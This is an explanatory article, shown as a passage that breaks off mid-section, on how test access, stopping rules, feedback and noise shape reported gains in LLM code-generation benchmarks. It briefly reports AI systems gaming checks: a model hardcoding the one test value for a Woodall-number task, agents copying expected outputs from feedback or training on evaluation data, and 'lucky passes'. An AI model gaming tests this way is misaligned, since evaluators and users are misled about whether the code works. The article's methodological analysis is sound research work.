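# How test access, stopping rules and feedback affect reported gains in LLM code generation

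## What are the parts of a test-based evaluation of code generation?

Code generation is the task of turning a description in ordinary language into a working program. Researchers use benchmarks to measure how well a large language model (LLM) does this. A benchmark is a fixed collection of programming tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and the rule is almost always to run the program on tests. A test pairs an input with the output that a correct program should return.

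Running generated code is a better way to judge whether it is correct than comparing its text with a reference solution, because programs that look different can do the same thing. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) plotted the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect programs. BLEU is a measure of word overlap from machine translation. The two distributions overlapped so much that a higher BLEU score was poor evidence that a program worked.

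Papers on code generation often report that a new method raises the share of tasks a model solves. Part of such a gain can come from how the evaluation was run, including which tests the system could use while it worked, how many programs it tried before submitting one, and whether the model received feedback on what went wrong.

### One task from description to score

Suppose a system must write a program that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list. The task comes with one public test, an input-output example that the system may use while it works. Here it is the list [1, 2, 3] with the answer 2. The evaluators also have a hidden test, the list [3, 3, 1] with the answer 1, which they keep from the system and use only to score the program it submits.

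Suppose the model first writes `max(xs)`, which returns the largest value. On the public test input [1, 2, 3], this returns 3 instead of 2, so the program fails. A refinement loop (a procedure that generates a program, checks it, and generates again) then prompts the model again, and it writes `sorted(xs)[-2]`. This program sorts the list in ascending order and takes the second value from the end, so it returns 2 and passes. If the loop's stopping rule (the condition that ends it) is "pass every public test or reach ten rounds", the loop ends and the system submits `sorted(xs)[-2]`.

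The evaluation then scores the program on [3, 3, 1]. The program sorts the list into [1, 3, 3] and returns the second value from the end, which is 3, but the right answer is 1. It counts the two 3s as separate values, an error the public test could not expose. (`sorted(set(xs))[-2]` removes duplicates first and passes both tests.) A wrong program that passes the tests used to check it, as this one passed the public test, is a false positive.

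The main result reported is usually Pass@1, the share of tasks for which the one submitted program passes every scoring test. Pass@1 gives no partial credit, which can greatly affect the score. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, found that an early model, GPT-Neo, passed about 15 percent of the individual tests on introductory problems but fully solved only 3.9 percent of those problems.

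*What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (2024) puts the loop in symbols. If $\pi$ is the model, $p_i$ the prompt in round $i$ and $c_i$ the program it writes in that round, then

$$c_i \sim \pi(\cdot \mid p_1, c_1, p_2, \ldots, c_{i-1}, p_i).$$

The model samples each program given all the earlier prompts and programs. The loop ends at round $T$, when $c_T$ passes all the public tests or the number of rounds reaches its maximum. Only $c_T$ is run on the hidden tests. In the example, $T$ is 2, so `max(xs)` is not scored.

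The split between public and hidden tests comes from programming contests. As Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) describe in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, contestants get a few worked examples, debug against them as often as they like, and then submit to a server that runs a much larger hidden set of tests. The server reports whether the submission passed, but not necessarily why it failed, and wrong submissions are penalized. Li, Choi and colleagues likewise let their system, AlphaCode, choose its submissions using only information a contestant would have.

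### What five common benchmarks contain

HumanEval, from Chen, Tworek and colleagues, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The model receives a function's name and its docstring, the comment that explains what the function should do. The docstring often includes an example or two, but the prompt does not include the tests used for scoring.

MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) has 974 short Python tasks, each with three tests written as `assert` statements. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP. It put all three tests in the prompt and scored the programs on the same three, so MBPP in its standard form has no hidden tests.

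APPS has 10,000 problems from coding websites. Half are for testing, with an average of 21.2 tests per problem, though some have only two. The system normally gets the examples in the problem description. In 2021, the best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tried solved about 1 percent of the test problems. *Bridging the Gap between User Intent and LLM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini-3-Flash solved 79 percent of a 300-problem sample, with one program per problem and no loop.

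CodeContests is the dataset that Li, Choi and colleagues made for AlphaCode. Its 165 test problems average 1.7 example tests each, which the system may use, and 9.4 hidden tests. The team added about 193 more tests per problem by altering existing inputs, to catch wrong programs that passed the original tests.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) collects recent contest problems and records their release dates, so evaluators can pick problems newer than a model's training data. It puts the example tests in the prompt and scores solutions on unseen tests.

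You can't tell from a benchmark's name which tests a system had access to. *Dr. Boot* (2025) uses MBPP but shows the model only the first assert. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses MBPP+, an extension with many more tests. It divides the tests into a public set and a hidden set, draws feedback only from the public set, and counts a program as correct only if it passes both. Comparing scores from these papers directly would be misleading because they evaluate systems differently on much the same tasks.

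### Four places where tests enter

An evaluation can use tests to prompt the model, to decide when to stop or which program to select, to give the model feedback, and to score the result. An evaluator can change each of these uses without changing the others.

| Place | One setting | Another setting |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The description includes "[1, 2, 3] gives 2" | The description is the sentence alone |
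| Stop or select | The system submits the first program that returns 2 on [1, 2, 3] | The system submits whatever the model writes first |
| Feedback | The model gets "expected 2, got 3" before it tries again | The model gets only a request for another program |
| Score | The evaluator runs [3, 3, 1] | The evaluator runs [1, 2, 3] again |

Austin and colleagues varied only the prompt. They showed a 137-billion-parameter model zero to three of a task's asserts and scored its programs on the same tests each time. With only the function's name in place of asserts, 10.23 percent of the sampled programs solved their task. This rose to 15.30 percent with one assert and 16.77 percent with all three. Because the second and third asserts added so little, the team concluded that the model mostly wasn't using them to reason about what the program should do. The first assert may have helped mainly by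 showing what the arguments look like. The model dates from 2021, and these effect sizes probably don't carry over to current models.

One exception was a task that asked for a function to recognise Woodall numbers, an integer sequence, and gave 383 as the only positive example. The model wrote a program that returned True for 383 and False for everything else. This counted as a solution because the prompt and the scoring used the same asserts. The equivalent for the second-largest task would be a program that always returns 2.

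Selection can also work by itself. Chen, Tworek and colleagues drew 1,000 programs per APPS problem from Codex, a GPT model with further training on code, and submitted only from those that passed the three public tests in the problem description. On introductory problems, the share solved by a single submission rose from 4.14 to 22.78 percent, though they note that a different sampling setting would have raised the 4.14 percent figure somewhat. The model was the same in both conditions and received no feedback about failures, so all of the improvement came from drawing more programs and using the public tests to select among them.

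The third place is execution feedback, the information a model receives from running a program. It ranges from just "wrong" to a full trace. Chen, Xu and colleagues supply runtime errors along with the inputs and outputs of the failed public tests. *RLEF* (2024), which trains models to use such feedback, adds the results to the conversation whenever a public test fails and scores the final program on a separate private set. One reason it gives for the separation is that a model could otherwise copy the expected outputs from the feedback into its next program. *MURPHY* (2025) also uses visible tests for refinement and hidden tests for Pass@1.

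An evaluation that adds feedback can easily add a second attempt too. In LiveCodeBench's self-repair scenario, a model whose first program fails is given the error message or a failing test, then writes another program. Jain and colleagues report Pass@1 for this scenario and for ordinary generation. The difference between the two scores combines the effect of the feedback with the effect of a second attempt, which might have helped even without feedback.

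Changing how a program is scored can turn a success into a failure, even when the program and the way the system produced it stay the same. In the example task, `sorted(xs)[-2]` passes on [1, 2, 3] but fails on [3, 3, 1].

### Three kinds of validity

*The Hidden Methodological Layer* (Gomes, Palomba and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard names and definitions that software engineering researchers use for the ways a result can mislead. Three of them matter most for code generation.

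Internal validity is the degree to which an observed effect is due to the thing under study rather than some other factor. Imagine a new prompting method that runs inside a ten-round loop, and a comparison system that writes one program and submits it. If the new method solves more tasks, the gain may come from the prompting or from the nine extra tries. The number of tries is a confound, a difference between the two systems, other than the method, that could explain the difference in score. Chen, Xu and colleagues control for this confound by giving every method the same 24 checks per problem, including a baseline that only draws independent programs. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) holds the model, its sampling settings and the number of samples fixed within each comparison. It also uses model-written tests only to guide repairs, and measures the reported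 outcome on a separate benchmark. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) includes suitable baselines among its eight guidelines. Choosing a baseline for a loop takes more care, because a loop changes several things at once.

Construct validity is whether the score measures what it is meant to measure, here the correctness of the code. One MBPP task asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string, but none of its three tests contains the character more than twice. Every program that Austin and colleagues' best model wrote for this task deleted all occurrences and still passed. The team then wrote harder tests for 50 problems. Of the 33 that the model had solved under the original tests, 29 still counted as solved under the new ones.

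Tests can also be too strict and reject a valid program that solves the problem differently. OpenAI points out that tests from real software projects sometimes have this flaw because developers wrote them to confirm one particular change, not to define what any acceptable solution must do. Problems of this sort get less attention than they should. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks of all kinds and found that only 53.4 percent of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity.

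External validity is whether a result holds outside the study. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the benchmark's tests. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68 percent of the human patches that the projects had merged. It doesn't measure what current systems can do, because the newest agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none could revise its patches after review, as a human contributor would. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the issue. The latter rejections arguably also show a failure of construct validity, since the tests had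 passed patches that didn't work.

### Three choices in testing a refinement loop

Anyone who tests a refinement loop has to decide what number to report, when the loop stops, and what the model receives between rounds. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested REA-Coder, a system that checks a model's understanding of a task before the model writes code. They reported Pass@1, used the public tests to decide when to stop, and withheld execution feedback.

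There are good reasons for each choice of metric, stopping rule and feedback. Pass@1 suits a developer who will look at one program, which is why many papers prefer it to Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes every scoring test. But a Pass@1 figure alone doesn't show whether the system wrote one program or ten before it submitted. Stopping on public tests means the system doesn't use the scoring tests to decide when to stop, much as in a programming contest. Withholding execution feedback rules out error messages as the source of a model's improvement.

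Even without feedback, the public tests still determine whether the model gets another try. In the second-largest task, a loop without feedback would reject `max(xs)` because it failed a test, then prompt the model again without telling it that 3 was the wrong answer.

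## What does Pass@1 measure when a system makes several attempts?

Papers often list the Pass@1 of a ten-round refinement loop in the same column as the Pass@1 of a single model call. Starting with Pass@k makes the difference easier to see, because k gives the number of attempts explicitly.

### The Pass@k estimator

The obvious way to measure Pass@k is to draw k programs per task and check whether any of them passes. That gives a single yes or no per task, so the score moves around a lot from one run to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues instead drew n = 200 programs for each HumanEval task, counted the c programs that passed, and averaged this quantity over the tasks:

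$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose k programs from all n, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose k from the n − c failures. The fraction is therefore the share of k-program groups in which every program fails.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for the second-largest task and three of them pass. Pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten programs, and 21 of those selections contain only failures, so the Pass@5 estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917.

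The estimator is unbiased, which means that its expected value, the average over many repetitions of the experiment, equals the true value. Let p be the model's true chance of writing a passing program in one try. Then k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The same is true of any k programs picked from the n without looking at their results. The fraction in the formula is an average over every such group, and averaging doesn't change the expected value, so the fraction's expected value is also (1 − p)^k. The estimator's expected value is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is the true Pass@k for that task.

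Putting the measured rate into 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives too low a score on average. In the example, it gives 0.832 instead of 0.917. The formula treats the k programs as draws with replacement, so the same failing program can be drawn twice. The bias shrinks as n grows, so a team could appear to have a better model just by sampling more programs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that some bias remained even when n was more than five times k.

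### Three numbers that papers call Pass@1

One way to measure Pass@1 is with greedy decoding (temperature 0), in which the model picks the most probable next token, a word or piece of a word, at each step. The evaluator runs the model once per task and reports the share of tasks solved.

Pass@1 can also be an average over samples. The evaluator sets the temperature above 0 so that the model chooses tokens partly at random, then draws n programs per task and reports the average of c/n, where c is the number of correct programs. This is the Pass@k formula with k = 1.

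Pass@1 describes a single try by the model, but its value can depend on the sampling temperature. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A coding agent is a model inside a program that lets it read files and run commands over many steps. An agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 20.4 percent of tasks at temperature 0 and 31.4 percent at temperature 1. Temperature made no significant difference with another model, Devstral-2.

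A system's Pass@1 is the share of tasks it solves with the one program it submits, even if it writes many others internally first. Chen, Tworek and colleagues give an early example in which the system chose its program without running any tests. Their model Codex-S solved 37.7 percent of HumanEval with one sample. When they drew 100 samples and submitted the one to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5 percent. An oracle that used the scoring tests to pick from the 100 would solve 77.5 percent, which is the Pass@100. The 44.5 percent is a legitimate Pass@1, even though it took 100 samples per task, because the system submitted only one program per task and chose it without the scoring tests.

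Such a score describes the system fairly. The user gets one program for each task, and the score is the share of tasks on which that program works. The system's discarded drafts are no more relevant to the user than a human programmer's would be.

A system that makes several attempts can have a higher Pass@1 than a single model call even when the model and prompt are the same. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of solving each task in one try. With ten independent tries and a perfect check that tells it when to stop, it would solve 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent, of the tasks. Real checks let some wrong programs through, so actual gains are smaller, but comparing a new method tested inside such a loop with a single call would still credit the method with whatever the extra tries contributed.

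Average Pass@1 can't tell us how much extra attempts contribute. A model could score 30 percent by always solving three tasks in ten and never solving the other seven, in which case ten attempts would solve no more tasks than one. This is why the Pass@k formula is applied to each task separately before averaging.

### Labels that show the number of attempts

Li, Choi and colleagues reported AlphaCode's results as n@k, the percentage of problems solved with n submissions chosen from k samples. They usually used 10@k. Pass@k is the special case k@k, in which the system submits all k samples, so it is an upper limit on what any method of choosing from those samples could achieve.

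In this notation, 1@1 measures a single model call, and 1@10 measures a system that writes ten programs and submits one. Both are called Pass@1 elsewhere. Li, Choi and colleagues stress that k, the number of programs sampled, has to be the same in any comparison, because their solve rate kept rising as they drew more samples.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues define filtered Pass@k as the pass rate among only those samples that pass the public tests. The 22.78 percent for Codex on APPS in the previous section was a filtered Pass@1 based on 1,000 samples. After each round of a loop, *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) reports "cumulative pass@1", which counts a task as solved if any round so far has solved it.

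| Label | Programs written per task | Programs run on the scoring tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1, greedy | 1 | 1 |
| Pass@1, averaged over n samples | n | All n, with credit of c/n |
| Pass@10 | 10 or more | All; the formula gives the chance that a group of 10 contains a pass |
| 1@10 | 10 | 1, which the system chooses |
| Filtered Pass@1 | 1,000 in the Codex experiment | Those that pass the public tests, for an average pass rate |
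| Cumulative pass@1 after 10 rounds | Up to 10 | Every one, and any pass counts |

Cumulative pass@1 is closer to Pass@10 than to a system's Pass@1, because it counts a task as solved if any round produces a correct program. If a loop writes a correct program in round two and breaks it in round three, the task still counts as solved, even if the user receives the broken program. Unlike the samples behind Pass@10, though, the programs in a loop aren't independent, since each can build on the one before.

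Some recent papers report first attempts separately from later ones. *CP-Agent* (2026) reserves Pass@1 for the model's first program and uses Refine@K for scores after refinement. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026) tests models on 26 C++ tasks and reports the number solved in the first round, the number solved by the end of the second round, and "conditional recovery", the share of first-round failures that the second round fixes. If one model solves 13 tasks in the first round and then fixes 4 of its 13 failures, while another solves 9 and fixes 8 of 17, both finish with 17 tasks. The cumulative score alone would not show that the first model solved more tasks initially and the second repaired a larger share of its failures.

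### How precise is one pass rate?

Even a clearly labelled score is an estimate from a limited set of tasks. Suppose a system's true solve rate is near 67 percent and the benchmark has 165 tasks, as the CodeContests test set does. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.67 \times 0.33}{165}} \approx 0.037$$

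or 3.7 percentage points. A 95 percent interval reaches about 7 points in each direction, roughly from 60 to 74 percent. One task is worth 0.6 points, so a reported gain of 2 points comes down to about three tasks.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides this error into two parts. Prediction noise arises because the model writes different programs when it tries the same task again. Data noise arises because the benchmark uses one set of tasks when another would have served equally well. The variances of the two parts add up to the total variance.

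Repeated runs reduce only the prediction noise. If a system has a 67 percent chance of solving each of the 165 tasks, all of its 3.7 points are prediction noise, and averaging 100 runs would cut them to about 0.4. If a system instead always solves 67 percent of the tasks and never solves the rest, its score is the same in every run, and someone who looked only at repeated runs would think the measurement was exact. But another 165 tasks could easily have contained a few more or fewer that the system can solve, so the 3.7 points remain however often the evaluator repeats the run.

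Real systems fall between these two extremes. The DeepSWE-preview agent averaged 31.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs. The formula gives 2.1 points for one run on 500 tasks, so an error bar based only on reruns would be about half as wide as it should be for a claim about tasks in general.

The difference between two systems' scores includes the error in both. Wang calculates that each score has a standard error of about 4 points on HumanEval's 164 tasks when solve rates are near 50 percent. If the evaluator treats the two scores as independent, the difference must reach about 11 points to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Paired tests, which compare the systems task by task, can detect smaller differences. Many published gains are well below 11 points.

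### Why identical settings can give different programs

Many researchers try to remove prediction noise by setting the temperature to 0 and running the model once. This removes the deliberate randomness, but the output can still change if the model is run again.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A model adds many numbers to score each possible next token. If the top two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and every later token depends on the one the model picked.

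*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes changes in the order of additions between identical requests to the server's workload. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size affects how the hardware splits up its sums. Users can't control the batch size because it depends on how many other people are sending requests. The article rejects the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, because the operations a model uses to generate text normally give identical results when the batch is identical.

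The company sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix makes the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with an improved version of the fix.

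These differences carry over to code benchmarks. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models at temperature 0 on the easy problems of LiveCodeBench, using 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the standard deviation of accuracy across the combinations was between 0.8 and 2.3 points, depending on the model. With 32-bit numbers, it was below 0.4 points for all four. Yuan, Li and colleagues recommend either averaging several sampled runs and reporting error bars, or using 32-bit arithmetic for a single greedy run.

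The longer an agent runs, the more a small early difference can affect the result. In one case from Bjarnason and colleagues, two runs at temperature 0 on the same Django bug produced the same first 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. In the other, it searched the whole directory and solved the task. For each of their 12 combinations of model, agent program and temperature, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They calculate that detecting a true gain of 2 points would typically take about 9 runs of each agent, and a gain of 1 point about 36.

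### Fifty-two runs of the same agent

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) examines repeated runs from the perspective of a team with one job to do. The researchers gave coding agents a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late and asked them to improve it. Each agent could run 40 experiments. The researchers then scored each agent's final program on a million unseen flights, using AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The starting program scored 0.7148.

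The main experiment combined three agents with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times under fixed settings. The pairings' averages differed by at most 0.0095, while the typical standard deviation between runs of one pairing was 0.0107, so rerunning an agent usually changed the result by more than replacing it would have. When two agents were compared on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. Reliably telling these agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model.

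Making several attempts was much more useful for getting a good program than for ranking agents. Keeping the best of three attempts, chosen using data the agents were allowed to use, raised the median AUC by 0.0081. Replacing one of the models with a larger one from the same family, at about fifteen times the list price, raised the average by 0.0091. A paper that compared a three-attempt system with a single run could report a gain almost as large as the gain from using a much more expensive model.

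Before choosing among the 312 runs, the researchers rejected ten that broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on data meant only for evaluation. Because there were so few, keeping them would have barely changed the median best-of-three score, from 0.7493 to 0.7499. But the rejected runs included the seven highest scores in the experiment, so the more attempts a team makes, the more likely it is that the highest-scoring one broke the rules.

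These results come from one task with a continuous score, so the effect sizes don't translate into points of Pass@1. Even on the same task, only a third of the improvement over the starting program remained when the researchers tested the programs on flights from the following year. But the difference between choosing a good result and ranking systems applies to Pass@1 too, and I expect ranking systems to be at least as hard with a yes or no per task.

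### What one program leaves out

The case for Pass@1 is that a developer usually looks at one program. Chen, Tworek and colleagues make this point about autocomplete, where there are often no tests for choosing between candidates and a list of a hundred suggestions would be useless. Pass@100 may show that a model can sometimes solve a problem, but the developer would still have to find a correct program among the hundred.

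Pass@1 doesn't include cost. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) tested three published agent systems on HumanEval against simple baselines. One baseline called the model again whenever its program failed the public tests, up to five times, gradually raising the temperature. The best agent system was not significantly more accurate than this baseline. Two of the systems cost over 50 percent more than the baseline, and the third cost over 50 times more. The tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the team acknowledged that elaborate systems might do better on harder tasks. Large cost differences persist, though. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that the flight task cost $0.08 per run with one agent and $1.86 with another on the same model, mainly because the provider could reuse far less of the second agent's earlier input.

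It also leaves out reliability. A metric called pass^k gives the chance that all k attempts succeed, which for each task is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Of the two imaginary models with a Pass@1 of 30 percent, the one that always solves the same three tasks in ten has a pass^5 of 30 percent, while the one with a 30 percent chance of solving each task has a pass^5 of 0.2 percent. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a real agent with a Pass@1 of 34.4 percent, a Pass@5 of 52.9 percent and a pass^5 of 15.5 percent. Someone who runs an agent unattended every night would care more about pass^5 than the other two figures.

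Finally, code that passes the tests can still be poor code. *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists efficiency, readability and maintainability among the qualities that evaluators measure separately, some of them through human review. How an agent reached its answer can also matter. *AgentLens* (2026) examined 1,815 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified tasks and classed 10.7 percent of the passing ones as "Lucky Passes", which involved behavior such as retrying blindly, breaking code that had worked, or never checking the result. The rate ranged from 0.5 to 23.2 percent across eight models, and some models moved by as many as five places when ranked by process quality instead of pass rate.

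## How well does passing public tests predict correctness?

Many refinement loops end as soon as a program passes every public test, so their value depends on how often such a program is correct. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an incorrect program that passes them all. The task is to find the smallest light radius at which the lanterns on a street light its whole length. The model's program checks the gaps between neighbouring lanterns and the gap at the far end, but it doesn't check the stretch before the first lantern. On a street of length 10 with lanterns at 8 and 9, it returns 1 when the right answer is 8.

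The bug gives a wrong answer only when the stretch before the first lantern needs a larger radius than any other part of the street, so even a hundred tests would miss it if none had that property.

Correct programs pass every valid test, but some wrong programs also pass the public tests. Pass@1 computed on public tests counts them all as correct. A loop makes this worse because it discards programs that fail the public tests and keeps trying until one passes, even if that one is wrong. Li, Choi and colleagues' AlphaCode models could produce at least one program that passed the example tests for about 90 percent of contest problems, but their best model solved only 34.2 percent of held-out problems, even with ten submissions per problem.

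### False positives and false rejections

Tests can also fail a correct program, which is a false rejection. This happens when the expected output is wrong, when the input breaks the task's own rules, or when the test accepts only one of several valid answers. Suppose a model writes one program for each of 100 tasks:

| | Passes the tests | Fails the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 57 | 3 |
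| Wrong program | 10 | 30 |

The measured score is 67 percent, although only 60 percent of the programs are correct. The ten false positives raise the score and the three false rejections lower it, so the two errors partly cancel.

"False-positive rate" can mean several things here. Ten of the 100 tasks, or 10 percent, end in false positives, meaning wrong programs that pass the tests. Those ten programs are 15 percent of the 67 that pass and 25 percent of the 40 that are wrong. *AutoCode* (2025), which generates tests for contest problems, uses the last measure, the share of wrong programs accepted. *AetherCode* (2025) reports the complement, the share of wrong programs rejected.

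The choice of denominator can make the same result look very different. Hendrycks and colleagues manually checked the 12 GPT-Neo programs that passed both tests on APPS problems with only two tests. Eight were wrong, some of them probably having passed by luck because the answers were yes or no. The team divided these 8 by the 886 two-test problems that the model hadn't solved correctly, and reported a false-positive rate below 1 percent. That rate describes how often the tests let wrong programs through, but two-thirds of the passing programs were wrong, and the model got credit for 12 problems when it had solved 4.

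The link between these rates depends on how good the model is. Let $q$ be the share of its programs that are correct, $a$ the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, and $b$ the share of correct programs that they reject. Then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{a(1-q)}{a(1-q) + (1-b)q}$$

If tests accept 5 percent of wrong programs and all correct ones, the share of passing programs that are wrong depends on how often the model is right. When 1 percent of a model's programs are correct, 83 percent of those that pass are wrong, compared with about 1 percent when 80 percent are correct. This share, measured on a weak model, is therefore a poor guide to the share for a strong one. False positives could still matter as models improve, because a better model's mistakes may be subtler, which would raise $a$, the fraction of wrong programs that the tests accept.

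### How often contest-style tests accept wrong programs

Li, Choi and colleagues estimated how often programs that pass the tests are wrong. For each of several datasets, they took 50 problems for which a one-billion-parameter model had written a passing program, and checked one such program per problem by hand. On APPS, 60 percent of these programs were wrong, and on HumanEval, 30 percent. On CodeContests, 62 percent were wrong with the original tests. After the team added tests and dropped problems with too few, 4 percent (2 of 50) were wrong. The team kept a new test input only if 30 known correct solutions all gave the same output for it. Counting programs that were correct but too slow for the contest raises the 4 percent to 46 percent.

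These figures come from 2022 and from very heavy sampling: 200 programs per problem on HumanEval, 10,000 on APPS and a million on CodeContests. As the team points out, more samples make it more likely that a wrong program passes the tests. Most programs that small models wrote in 2022 were also wrong. For both reasons, the 60 percent figure for APPS can't be applied to a current model's score.

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) tested the strongest models of the time, using one generated program per task. They built HumanEval+, which has about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval. ChatGPT wrote about 30 inputs for each task, and an automatic procedure made about 1,000 more by changing these slightly, such as by adding one to a number or removing an item from a list. A reference solution provided the correct outputs.

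GPT-4's score fell from 88.4 to 76.2 percent, a drop of 20 of the 164 tasks, or about 14 percent of the programs that had passed. In one typical failure, the task asked for the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which doesn't keep the order.

Some rankings changed too. On HumanEval, ChatGPT and the open model WizardCoder-CodeLlama both scored 73.2 percent, ahead of another open model, Phind-CodeLlama, at 71.3 percent. On HumanEval+, ChatGPT scored 63.4 percent, below both WizardCoder-CodeLlama (64.6 percent) and Phind-CodeLlama (67.1 percent).

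Adding tests at random is an inefficient way to get such results. Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on small selections from the full set. It still scored 86.0 percent on about 11 tests per task, chosen to run every branch of the reference solution that the full set reached. It scored 78.7 percent on about 14 tests per task, chosen because they had caught other models' wrong programs. Covering every branch can miss errors because a test may run a faulty line of code with an input that doesn't expose the fault.

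Stronger tests still lower the scores of newer models. *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of competition problems, reports that every model it tested scored lower as the number of tests grew, including reasoning models such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of these rates are for the tests used to score programs. If those tests include the public tests, of which there are usually only one to three, the public tests alone must let through at least as many wrong programs.

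Adding tests can reduce false positives but never increase them, because a wrong program that already fails will still fail. However, each new test may also reject a correct program. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) measured both effects. Generated tests cut the average share of wrong solutions accepted from 8.27 to 2.11 percent and did not raise that share on any problem. But on 134 of the 257 problems that received generated tests, fewer known correct solutions passed than before, though the drop was small on most of them.

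False rejections often come from the reference solution or the checker. Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions, 11 percent of the total. One rejected 12-31-1999 as a date because of a missing pair of brackets, and none of the original tests revealed the error. The team rewrote all the reference solutions before using them to produce expected outputs. *CodeHacker* (2026), which generates tests to break particular contest solutions, first removes inputs that violate a problem's stated limits. It also uses an improved checker on problems that need custom judging, since a weak checker can give the wrong verdict.

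*AetherCode* reports that its tests accept every correct solution in its collection and reject every wrong one. The tests might still miss a new model's mistake if no solution in the collection contains it.

### How far repository benchmarks moved

*UTBoost* (2025) added generated tests to SWE-bench and repaired the program that reads the test results. It found 169 wrong patches that had counted as passes on SWE-bench Verified, and 11 of 45 leaderboard positions changed. The scores changed little, with the top two agents going from 55.0 and 54.2 percent to a tie at 53.6 percent.

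In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) first added tests for code that each fix affects but the existing tests never run. They then had a model write incorrect patches that still passed, and added tests to reject those. The new tests rejected 19.78 percent of 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, moving it from first place to fifth. Scores fell by an average of 14.56 points, compared with 0.70 points for the same agents under *UTBoost*'s tests. The measured false-positive rate evidently depends on how thorough the added tests are, as well as on the quality of the patches.

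The average drop was 16.46 points on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, so even difficult tasks can have weak tests.

Yu and colleagues' tests may have rejected some correct patches. The team inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which the tests required details of the reference patch that a valid alternative might lack. They corrected these tests before reporting the figures above. Leaving out the 53 tasks altogether gives an average drop of 11.22 points, so the result doesn't depend on the corrections. But the same team wrote and judged the tests, and some cases are debatable. In one, 25 patches failed because they didn't convert a database password to text, which matters only if someone sets a password that isn't already text.

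Even so, the direction is the same as in METR's maintainer reviews. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) attributes 36.4 percent of the patches it judged certainly incorrect to faulty extra changes in behavior. Tests written for one fix are unlikely to cover an agent's other changes.

### DryRUN and the "overconfidence gap"

Silva and Perera (2026) argue in *DryRUN* that if public tests are this weak, a loop that relies on them might do harm. They compare two systems. CodeSIM, an existing system, plans a solution, writes a program and runs it on the public tests. If the program passes, CodeSIM submits it. If not, the model traces a failing test through the code without executing it, then repairs the plan or the code, with up to five rounds of planning and five of repair.

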